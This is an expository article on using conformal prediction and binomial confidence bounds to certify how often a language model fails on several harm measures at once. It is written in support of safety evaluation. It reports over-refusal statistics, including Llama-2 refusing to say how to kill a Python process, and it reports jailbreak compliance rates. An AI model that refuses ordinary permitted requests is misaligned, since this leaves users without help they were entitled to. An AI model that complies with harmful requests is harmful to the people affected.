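# Conformal guarantees for joint failures on several AI safety metrics

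## What a conformal guarantee promises about a single score

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use past scores to set a threshold and bound how often future scores will exceed it. The bound holds for finite samples and any distribution of scores, regardless of the quality of the model that produced them. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) is a recent textbook.

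Such a bound is useful to developers of language models, the programs that write text in reply to a prompt. They cannot read every response before a user does, but they can grade a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest. A response may contain harmful content, refuse a legitimate request or assert something false, and it may do more than one of these at once. Guarantees about combinations of these failures build on the simpler case in which each response gets a single harm score, with higher scores meaning worse responses.

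### From graded responses to a threshold

Suppose a team runs the model on n prompts and grades the responses. These n labelled cases form the calibration set, and their scores are S₁, …, Sₙ. It is called a calibration set because the team uses it to translate a new score onto a scale that resembles a probability, as Vovk (2012) explains in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The next response's score, Sₙ₊₁, is still unknown.

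The team chooses a target level α, the largest share of future responses that it will accept above the threshold. It then sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and computes

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, written S₍ₖ₎. All scores up to the threshold make up the prediction set, and coverage is the probability that the new score falls inside it. The claim to prove is that coverage is at least 1−α.

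Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced this version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. It splits the data into one part for building the scoring rule and another for calibrating it. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both, but it must refit the model for every candidate value of the new outcome, which is rarely practical for a large neural network.

Keeping the training and calibration cases separate also matters for validity. A grader tends to fit its own training examples too well, so a threshold computed from those examples would be too low for new ones. A subtler mistake is to try two graders on the calibration set, keep the one that does better, and then calibrate it on the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent procedure as an exercise. Its coverage can fall below 1−α because the calibration cases helped choose the scoring rule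 and the new case did not, so their scores are no longer exchangeable.

A coverage statement also doesn't establish that the covered responses are harmless. The team chooses only α, and the data then determine the threshold. If the threshold comes out at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and graders consider anything above 0.5 dangerous, then 90% coverage is true but not very reassuring, because a covered response can still score in the dangerous range.

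### Exchangeability

The guarantee requires the n calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Formally, (S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁) has the same distribution as (S_σ(1), …, S_σ(n+1)) for every permutation σ of the indices. Loosely, someone given the n+1 scores in shuffled order could not tell from the values which one was new.

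Independent draws from one distribution, the usual assumption in machine learning, are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. If a team samples prompts at random from a stored log without putting them back, each draw affects what remains for the others, so the draws are dependent, yet every order is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. If 1 stands for a flagged response, both responses are flagged with probability 1/8, neither with probability 1/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 3/8. The responses are exchangeable because the two mixed outcomes are equally likely. They are also dependent, because a flag on one response cuts the chance of a flag on the other from 1/2 to 1/4.

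How much weaker exchangeability is than independence depends on the length of the sequence. De Finetti's theorem implies that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones, meaning it behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and every case were then drawn independently from it. Vovk (2025) notes in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that the two assumptions do not really differ for such sequences. They can differ substantially for finite sequences.

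Conformal prediction loses little by ignoring independence when the data are independent. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, revisits a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showing that any valid method of building prediction sets for independent data can be converted into a conformal one without making the sets much larger.

### Why the threshold covers the next score

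The proof needs nothing beyond counting. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. Put all n+1 scores in one list and sort them. By exchangeability, each of the (n+1)! possible orders is equally likely. For any given rank, exactly n! of those orders place the new score at that rank. The new score therefore has rank 1, rank 2 and so on up to rank n+1 with the same probability, n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1).

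2. The probability that the new score is among the k smallest of the n+1 is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α.

3. The combined list contains the unknown new score, so nobody can read a threshold off it. Fortunately the calibration scores alone are enough. If the new score is among the k smallest of the n+1, then at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, and the k-th smallest calibration score must lie above it. If the new score is not among the k smallest, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and so does the k-th smallest of them. The new score is thus at or below S₍ₖ₎ exactly when its rank in the full list is at most k.

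4. Hence the probability that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎ equals k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α.

If no scores are tied, the same count also gives an upper bound on coverage. Rounding (n+1)(1−α) up to a whole number adds less than 1, so coverage exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1).

If n = 99 and α = 10%, then (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The new response's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when added to these scores, and 90 of those ranks put it at or below the threshold, so coverage is exactly 90%.

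The "+1" determines whether the guarantee holds in small samples, though it makes little difference in large ones. With ten calibration scores and a 90% target, using the ninth smallest score as the threshold gives coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%, even though nine of the ten scores lie at or below it. The conformal rule rounds 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 up to 10 and uses the largest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%.

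Tied scores leave the lower bound on coverage intact but weaken the upper bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can then exceed the usual upper bound by as much as the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. This matters for graders that use a coarse scale. Suppose a grader marks responses from 1 to 5 and gives 97% of them a 1. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the 90th smallest score will almost always be 1, and true coverage will be 97% when the team asked for 90%. Breaking ties at random removes the excess.

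The argument can also be framed as a hypothesis test. The conformal p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one, all divided by n+1. The new score lies above the threshold exactly when this p-value is at most α. A team can therefore use the threshold as an alarm. If new responses are exchangeable with the calibration set, the alarm goes off for at most a fraction α of them on average.

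### The average calibration set and the one at hand

The guarantee holds on average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new response. In practice, a team draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and may keep it for months. The share of future responses that score at or below that threshold is a fixed number, which need not be exactly 90%.

If scores are independent and have the same continuous distribution, we can calculate the exact distribution of the threshold's true coverage. Let F(s) be the probability that a response scores at most s, so the true coverage is F(S₍ₖ₎). Applying F to a continuous score gives a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, so F(S₍ₖ₎) has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. This is the standard Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, regardless of how the original scores are distributed.

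For n = 99 and α = 10%, true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 90%, the guaranteed level. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, as it is here, the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 90%, and about 6% produce one below 85%. Coverage varies more with smaller calibration sets. With 30 calibration scores and the same target, true coverage falls below 85% with probability about 0.15 and below 80% with probability about 0.04 (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*).

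A marginal guarantee is one that holds on average in this sense. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes the guarantee as belonging to a predictor that nobody has calibrated yet. After calibration, the relevant quantity is calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage of the team's particular threshold. Checking that threshold on a finite test set adds a second source of random variation. With 200 test responses, the observed coverage in the example above would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, so a measured 86% would be weak evidence of a problem.

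A team can get a guarantee about its own threshold, but the threshold must be higher, so the guarantee places a weaker limit on how bad the covered responses can be. Vovk derived bounds of this kind in 2012 and traced their link to tolerance regions, a much older idea in statistics. The bounds use a second number, the confidence error δ, which is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set for which the stated bound is false. With 99 independent scores, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold has to move up from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. True coverage then falls below 90% for only about 2.5% of calibration sets.

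Exchangeability alone does not support this stronger guarantee about coverage given the calibration set. Suppose we shuffle 100 stored responses with distinct scores, calibrate on 99 and hold back the last. The scores are exchangeable, so the rank proof applies. But the full set of 100 scores is fixed, so the 99 calibration scores determine the held-back one. Coverage given the calibration set is therefore 1 in 90% of shuffles and 0 in the rest. So Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent data for their calibration-conditional results. Exchangeability does give a partial guarantee for long deployments. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques that if the stream of new cases is exchangeable with the calibration set, the share of new cases covered converges, as the stream grows, to a limit that again follows a Beta law.

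The Beta law holds for split conformal prediction but not for conformal prediction in general. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule under which the coverage given the training set is zero with probability close to α, even with independent data. The rule is contrived, and they do not suggest that ordinary scoring rules behave this way.

The guarantee is marginal over new prompts as well as over calibration sets, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of prompt than for others. More calibration data will not fix this. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, so the overall rate is wrong for both groups. Similarly, suppose that 90% of prompts are routine and the other 10% are medical questions. If the threshold covers 95% of responses to the routine prompts, coverage on the medical questions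 could be as low as 45% and overall coverage would still be 90%.

### How many labelled cases a small α requires

A safety team will usually want α well below 10%, but the size of the calibration set, n, limits how small α can usefully be. If α is smaller than 1/(n+1), then (n+1)(1−α) is greater than n and rounds up to n+1. The threshold would have to be the (n+1)-th smallest of n scores, which does not exist, so by convention it is set to infinity. An infinite threshold covers every possible score, which makes the guarantee true but uninformative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), by Angelopoulos and Bates, sets this case aside as trivial.

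The highest threshold the rule can take from the data is the largest of the n calibration scores. If there are no ties, a new score exceeds it with probability exactly 1/(n+1), so with 99 cases the smallest useful α is 1%. To set α at one response in 100,000, a team needs 99,999 labelled cases, and improving the grader won't reduce that number.

With the smallest calibration set that α allows, the share of future responses above the threshold can also be far from α. For α = 1%, that set has 99 independent scores, and the threshold is the largest of them. The share of future responses above it averages 1% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. In about 13.5% of calibration sets, the true share is more than 2%, double the target.

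Both considerations favour larger calibration sets. The rank proof holds for any calibration set size n, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) stresses that actual coverage varies more around its average when the set is smaller. The figures below assume independent scores without ties, and the middle three columns use α = 10%.

| Calibration cases (n) | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Smallest useful α |
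|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28th | 5.2 points | about 15% | 3.2% |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | about 6% | 1% |
| 999 | 900th | 0.9 points | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 9,000th | 0.3 points | under 0.001% | 0.01% |

Collecting ten times as many labels cuts the spread by a factor of about three, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n. The smallest useful α falls faster, in proportion to 1/(n+1). The limit on α is therefore usually the first obstacle for rare harms, while the spread is usually the first obstacle for common ones.

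### The two premises

The proof uses only exchangeability and an ordering of the scores. It does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, the architecture of the language model or the quality of the grader. Coverage is the same with a poor grader as with a good one, though the guarantee then applies to the scores the grader assigns and not to the harm itself.

Finding the 90th smallest score in the calibration set is possible only if any two scores can be compared. Single numbers already have an order, but lists of numbers need a rule for ranking them. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods for vector-valued outputs, all of which need such a rule before they can set a threshold.

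The first step assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the n+1 scores is equally likely. Without it, the new score's rank need not be uniform, and the probability k/(n+1) may no longer hold. A random sample of the traffic the model will serve satisfies this condition by design, but prompts that testers wrote to provoke failures generally do not.

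## What counts as failing on several harm dimensions at once

A team has to decide which lists of scores count as failures before it can rank them. Suppose an assistant answers questions from the public, and graders score each response on three harm dimensions: harmful content, wrongful refusal (declining a request the assistant should have met) and false claims. The three scores form the response's score vector. A response fails on a dimension when its score there exceeds a limit the team has set.

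In this illustrative example, 2% of the assistant's responses fail on harmful content, 5% on wrongful refusal and 10% on false claims. The 2% rate is realistic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two Qwen and two Llama models gave harmful responses to between 1.5% and 3.1% of prompts, even though 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious.

Let H, R and C equal 1 when a response fails on harmful content, wrongful refusal and false claims respectively, and 0 otherwise. A joint failure is any stated combination of these. Four kinds of event are useful:

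- Any-failure: the response fails on at least one dimension, so H + R + C ≥ 1.
- At-least-k failure: it fails on k or more dimensions, so H + R + C ≥ k.
- All-failure: it fails on every dimension, so H + R + C = 3.
- A named pair: it fails on two particular dimensions, for example H = C = 1, whatever happens on the third.

The right event depends on the use. A medical service may care most about harmful advice that rests on a false claim, but at-least-two failure gives that combination the same weight as a wrongful refusal that contains a factual error. None of these events measures severity. Accurate weapon-making instructions fail on only one dimension, and adding an error might make them less dangerous even though the response would then fail on two.

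### Bounds from separate failure rates

With three harm dimensions, each response shows one of eight patterns of passes and failures. The probabilities of the patterns add up to 1, so seven numbers specify them all. The failure rates on the individual dimensions give only three of these numbers. The other four are the probability of failing on both dimensions in each of the three pairs and the probability of failing on all three dimensions.

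The failure rates on two dimensions do not determine the share of responses that fail on both. *The Missing Corner* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a problem in causal inference. If the two rates are p and q, and a share c of responses fails on both, then p − c fail on the first only, q − c on the second only, and 1 − p − q + c on neither. None of these shares can be negative, so c must lie between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). In the running example, c can be anywhere from 0 to 2% for harmful content and false claims.

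The general version is known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For m dimensions with failure rates p₁, …, pₘ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m−1)) ≤ P(all-failure) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

max(p₁, …, pₘ) ≤ P(any-failure) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₘ).

The all-failure rate cannot exceed the lowest single failure rate, so it is at most 2% in the example. With m dimensions, its lower bound is above zero only if the failure rates add up to more than m − 1, or 200% for three dimensions. The any-failure rate is at least 10% because it includes every response with a false claim. It is at most 17%, the sum of the three rates, because that sum counts any overlaps more than once.

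If the failures were independent, the all-failure rate would be 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01%, and the any-failure rate would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 16.2%. The separate rates allow an all-failure rate up to 200 times as high as the independent one. The table shows four ways to arrange the same failures among 10,000 responses. Each row has 200 responses with harmful content, 500 wrongful refusals and 1,000 responses with false claims.

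| Arrangement | Any-failure | At-least-two failure | All-failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response fails twice | 1,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures are independent (rounded) | 1,621 | 78 | 1 |
| Every harmful response and every wrongful refusal contains a false claim, but none is both harmful and a refusal | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Every harmful response is also a wrongful refusal, and every wrongful refusal contains a false claim | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

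The last two rows have the same any-failure rate, but the all-failure rate is zero in one and at its maximum in the other. The at-least-two failure rate can reach 7%, well above the maximum all-failure rate. It can't go higher because a response that fails on at least two of the three dimensions must fail on harmful content or wrongful refusal, and those rates add up to 7%.

Separate benchmarks therefore cannot identify the joint rate. They are enough only when the target is loose. If the team accepts failure on every dimension in up to 3% of responses, the assistant meets the target because only 2% of its responses contain harmful content. A target of 0.1% lies inside the range that the separate rates allow, so the team has to count failures that occur in the same response. The team can estimate the rate of any joint event by scoring each response on every dimension.

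Survey data show how wide the bounds can be. In one dataset in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), the overlap between people with credit-card debt and people with car loans could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%, given the known share of people in each group. The observed overlap was 28.0%.

Measuring pairs of dimensions narrows the range but may not reduce it to a single value. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) studies how often all the components of an AI system succeed together, the complement of any-failure. It proves that the Fréchet bounds are the best possible without further information, and calls the independence assumption "wrong in the unsafe direction". In one of its tests, data on pairs of components guaranteed a joint success rate of at least about 0.25, while a fuller set of joint measurements guaranteed at least 0.41.

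*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) derives the tightest bounds for partly labelled responses when the overall rates are known. Such a response can have failed on every metric only if every recorded label is a failure. A team that needs only the all-failure rate can therefore skip fact-checking any response that has passed on harmful content, but it then won't know how often wrongful refusal and false claims occur together.

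### Combinations that the definitions exclude or create

If wrongful refusal means declining the whole request, a response that fails this way can hardly also contain harmful instructions. The all-failure rate is then close to zero, however common each failure is separately, so a limit on it would be easy to meet and would not protect anyone.

Some grading schemes give each response only one label, so they record zero overlap even when a response both refuses and complies. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used language models as judges to label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), usable help with a harmful goal takes precedence over any refusal phrases around it. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) likewise counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. These rules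 are sensible for deciding whether a model helped with a harmful request, but they cannot measure overlap.

Label definitions can also create overlap. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety benchmark, found the strongest co-occurrence between physical violence and the more serious of its two levels of hate. That level is defined to include violence against protected groups, so a high joint rate for the pair partly reflects the wording of the labels.

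A single answer can fail on all three dimensions if wrongful refusal includes declining part of a legitimate request. For example, a parent might ask how much fever medicine to give a child and what to do after a missed dose. The assistant might decline to discuss the normal dose, claim that the medicine cannot damage the liver, and suggest doubling the next dose. Failures on two dimensions are easier to find in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-2, asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". This is a wrongful refusal that contains a false claim.

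The rates for different harms can also have different denominators, because wrongful refusal can occur only on prompts that the assistant should have answered. Al Hasan and Biswas divide refusals of benign prompts by the number of benign prompts, and harmful responses to toxic prompts by the number of toxic prompts. These rates cannot be used directly in the Fréchet bounds, which need shares of the same set of responses. The running example therefore divides by the number of all responses and gives a justified refusal the lowest score for wrongful refusal. If 80% of prompts are benign and the assistant wrongly refuses 6.25% of them, the wrongful refusal rate used in the bounds is 5%.

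A refusal rate on risky prompts does not estimate how often a model refuses ordinary requests. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), refusals made up 77.7% of the safe responses that Qwen3.5-397B gave to queries about sexual and vulgar content, but the benchmark has no dedicated set of benign queries for measuring over-refusal.

Counting harmful content only on toxic prompts is also a mistake, because it could then never overlap with wrongful refusal. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators label 1,250 prompts and the responses of two OpenAI models. Of the 141 harmful responses, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe in every category. One of these prompts was a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument, and the model described how the device crushes fingers and breaks bones.

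If two rates add up to more than 100%, some replies must count towards both, provided the rates are calculated over the same replies. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested models with prompts designed to get round their safety training. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carried out the harmful request in 70.8% of replies, and 31.1% of replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear compliance. Because these rates add up to 101.9%, Pal infers that at least 1.9% of replies counted towards both. But Pal notes that the rates for unclear replies are not always based on the full 400 replies per model, and a modest difference in denominators could remove such a small overlap.

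### Correlation across models

Most research on how safety dimensions relate compares different models or versions of one model. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). They concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting its vulnerability to harmful prompts. On OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark built around harmless prompts that look risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the benign prompts but complied harmfully with 29.71% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, with rates of 0.80% and 0.16%.

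The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts, far more than any other model, and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones. Without Airavata-7B, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38 (p ≈ 0.09). This is weak evidence for a trade-off, but it makes the near-zero correlation a poor basis for calling the two failures unrelated.

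Changes to a single model often show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that models trained with R2D, an existing safety-training method, refused harmful requests at a high rate but often refused substantially more benign ones too. The trade-off is not fixed, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

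False claims and refusals trade off in a similar way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers to factual questions into correct, hallucinated (confidently false) and abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both correct on 38.80% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions. Telling it to abstain when evidence was lacking reduced hallucination to zero, but the model then declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

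The evidence on how false claims and harmful content are related is mixed. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, steered Llama-3-8B towards truthfulness by shifting its internal activations. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but compliance with harmful AdvBench prompts rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. They attribute this to some of the network's attention heads carrying information about both hallucination and refusal.

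In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the two failures moved together. They identified a set of neurons, under 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicts hallucination. Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely both to accept false premises and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding a general tendency to comply. Both interventions act on the network's feed-forward layers, but Mahmoud and colleagues steer along a single learned direction, while Gao and colleagues rescale selected neurons. Together, the results show no general rule for whether the two failures move in the same or opposite directions.

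None of these comparisons measures how often a single response fails on two dimensions at once. Suppose model A produces harmful content in 1% of responses and false claims in 5%, while model B has rates of 2% and 10%. Model B has higher rates of both, yet in each model the two kinds of failure might never occur in the same response. A joint guarantee for one model depends on how often its own responses fail in both ways.

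### Co-occurrence within one response

Hu and colleagues' data allow a direct check for only four kinds of harmful content. The annotators marked 37 responses for hate, 18 for self-harm, 58 for sexual content and 33 for violence. These 146 marks fell on 141 responses, so between two and five responses failed in more than one category. If failures in the four categories were independent, about 140 responses would have at least one failure, very close to the 141 observed.

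This agreement doesn't show that harms are independent in ordinary use. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover the four categories, and the published counts imply that each harmful prompt was harmful in exactly one of them. That design would tend to keep overlaps rare. The data also have no labels for wrongful refusal or false claims.

The most direct evidence on false claims and harm comes from medicine. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) inserted misleading statements into medical questions and had a clinical panel score the answers separately for correctness, uptake of the false statement and potential harm. Of 89 reviewed cases, 34 (38.2%) combined a wrong answer, material uptake and serious potential harm. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential harm. Counting only errors would not separate these two groups. The joint rate is high partly because the prompts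 were designed to mislead, so it does not estimate the rate for ordinary medical questions.

Sometimes researchers collect the necessary labels but publish only the separate rates. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians tagged 888 chatbot answers from late 2024 for faults such as unsafe advice, false or outdated content and missing information. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of each chatbot's answers had some problem, and between 5.0% and 13.5% were unsafe. The paper gives a rate for each fault but not for combinations, which anyone with the data could count from the tags.

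In the same study, all four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine of the 222 questions, whereas independence would predict about two. This suggests that failures are dependent partly because some questions are hard for every model. Part of the excess could also come from the grading, since a single physician assessed all four answers to each question, and a strict physician would have marked down all four.

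Hard prompts can make failures on different dimensions correlated in the same way, even if the failures are independent within each kind of prompt. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in the running example are hard, and that 11% of the responses to them contain harmful content and 55% contain false claims. On the remaining prompts, the rates are 1% and 5%. The overall rates are still 2% and 10%. But the share of responses with both failures is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.65%, more than three times the 0.2% expected if the failures were independent overall. If hard prompts made up 20% of traffic, the joint rate would be about 1.25%, even if the assistant hadn't changed.

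## Bounding a failure rate by counting, and how this differs from conformal prediction

Once a team has scored each response on every harm dimension and decided which combination counts as a joint failure, it can label each response 1 for a joint failure and 0 otherwise. It can then count the 1s and compute an upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate, using the standard exact method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The method doesn't require ranking score vectors, and the arithmetic is the same for any number of harm dimensions. The availability of this simpler method is a serious objection to using conformal prediction for safety claims, and the objection is right if the team only wants to know how often a fixed model fails.

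### The bound when no response fails

Suppose each response has the same unknown probability p of being a joint failure, independently of the others. The number of joint failures among n responses then has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have probability δ, the confidence error. If the team observes no joint failures, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n).

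1. The probability that all n responses pass is (1−p)ⁿ.

2. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the bound U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

3. If the true rate is above U, a clean result has probability below δ. A team that reports U after a clean result will therefore be wrong in fewer than a fraction δ of its audits.

For small rates, U is close to −ln(δ)/n. With δ = 5%, −ln(δ) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how many labelled responses a team needs to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below a given limit.

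| Limit on the joint failure rate | Responses needed with no failures | Responses needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the same bound to certify that a model reads long inputs without error. With 299 trials, a single failure anywhere rules out a 99% certificate, so a follow-up run used 473 trials to allow for one failure.

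A clean result is also likely only if the model's true joint failure rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, the chance of 2,995 clean responses is only about 22%. At the same true rate, a team that labels about 19,400 responses can allow up to 12 failures and has about an 82% chance of passing. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls this chance "certificate availability" and recommends calculating it before calibration, since the calculation requires only the sample size, the limit and a guess at the true rate.

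Common safety benchmarks are too small to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and found that none could support this limit even if the model passed every prompt. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time. However, seven of the eight suites are large enough to support a 1% limit, so Kaur rejects the view that benchmarks provide no information about safety.

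### What counts as one trial

The binomial formula treats the n responses as independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, so failures cluster. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of 25, and failures within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then n prompts give about as much information as 0.29n independent ones. The 2,995 clean responses would then count as about 880, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur warns that using this smaller count in the formula is only a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering itself.

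One way to handle dependence between errors is to count larger units. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, each trial is an input containing about 43,700 events, and the model passes only if it reads all of them correctly. Errors within an input can then depend on each other in any way without invalidating the bound. A safety team could similarly count a whole conversation as one trial, but the bound would then apply to conversations, not single responses.

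The choice of unit can make a published result hard to use. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which matters to users.

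The bound does not require every prompt to have the same failure probability. Suppose the team uses a fixed list of prompts with failure probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, whose average is p̄, and samples one response to each. The chance of seeing no failures is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which is never larger than (1 − p̄)ⁿ. The bound therefore still holds for the average failure rate on that list. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) uses a more general version of this comparison that also covers small nonzero failure counts. The bound does not apply to prompts outside the list unless the list is a random sample of them.

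The team must also fix n in advance, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) stresses. If a team discards its batch and starts again whenever it sees a failure, until it gets 299 clean responses in a row, even a model that fails 2% of the time will eventually pass. The same paper points out that the 95% describes how often the procedure works over repeated audits, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about the rate.

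### Two promises from the same 99 responses

Suppose a team sets α = 1% in advance, grades 99 responses and finds no joint failures. The conformal threshold is then the largest of the 99 scores, which is 0. The prediction set therefore contains only 0, which amounts to predicting that the next response will not be a joint failure. By the marginal guarantee, predictions made this way are wrong at most 1% of the time, on average over calibration sets. But the 95% binomial upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/99), or about 3%.

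These figures are consistent because they are probabilities of different events. The conformal prediction is wrong only if all 99 calibration responses pass and the next one fails, which has probability p(1−p)⁹⁹. If any calibration response fails, the largest score is 1 and the prediction set becomes {0, 1}. This set is never wrong, but it gives the team no information because it contains both possible outcomes.

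| True failure rate | Chance that all 99 responses pass | Error rate of the prediction "no failure" | Average error over all calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 37.0% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 3% | 4.9% | 3% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 10% | 0.0003% |

The average error peaks at 0.37%, when the failure rate is 1%. The conformal guarantee therefore holds for every model, even a very bad one, because a bad model almost always produces the uninformative set. A model with a 3% failure rate passes all 99 responses in 4.9% of audits. In those audits the team predicts "no failure" and is wrong for 3% of new responses, three times the level it chose. The binomial bound accounts for such lucky audits. It is about 3% because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 99 responses in less than 5% of audits.

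*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) distinguishes prediction sets, which are meant to contain a future outcome, from confidence sets, which are meant to contain a fixed property of the population, such as a failure rate. It is a mistake to read the prediction "no failure, at α = 1%" as a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, identify three published papers on the safety of control systems and robots in which researchers made this mistake, using conformal prediction to certify a rate of safe behaviour. They also show that the conformal guarantee does not reduce to the Clopper–Pearson interval when the data are binary, contrary to a claim in one of those papers.

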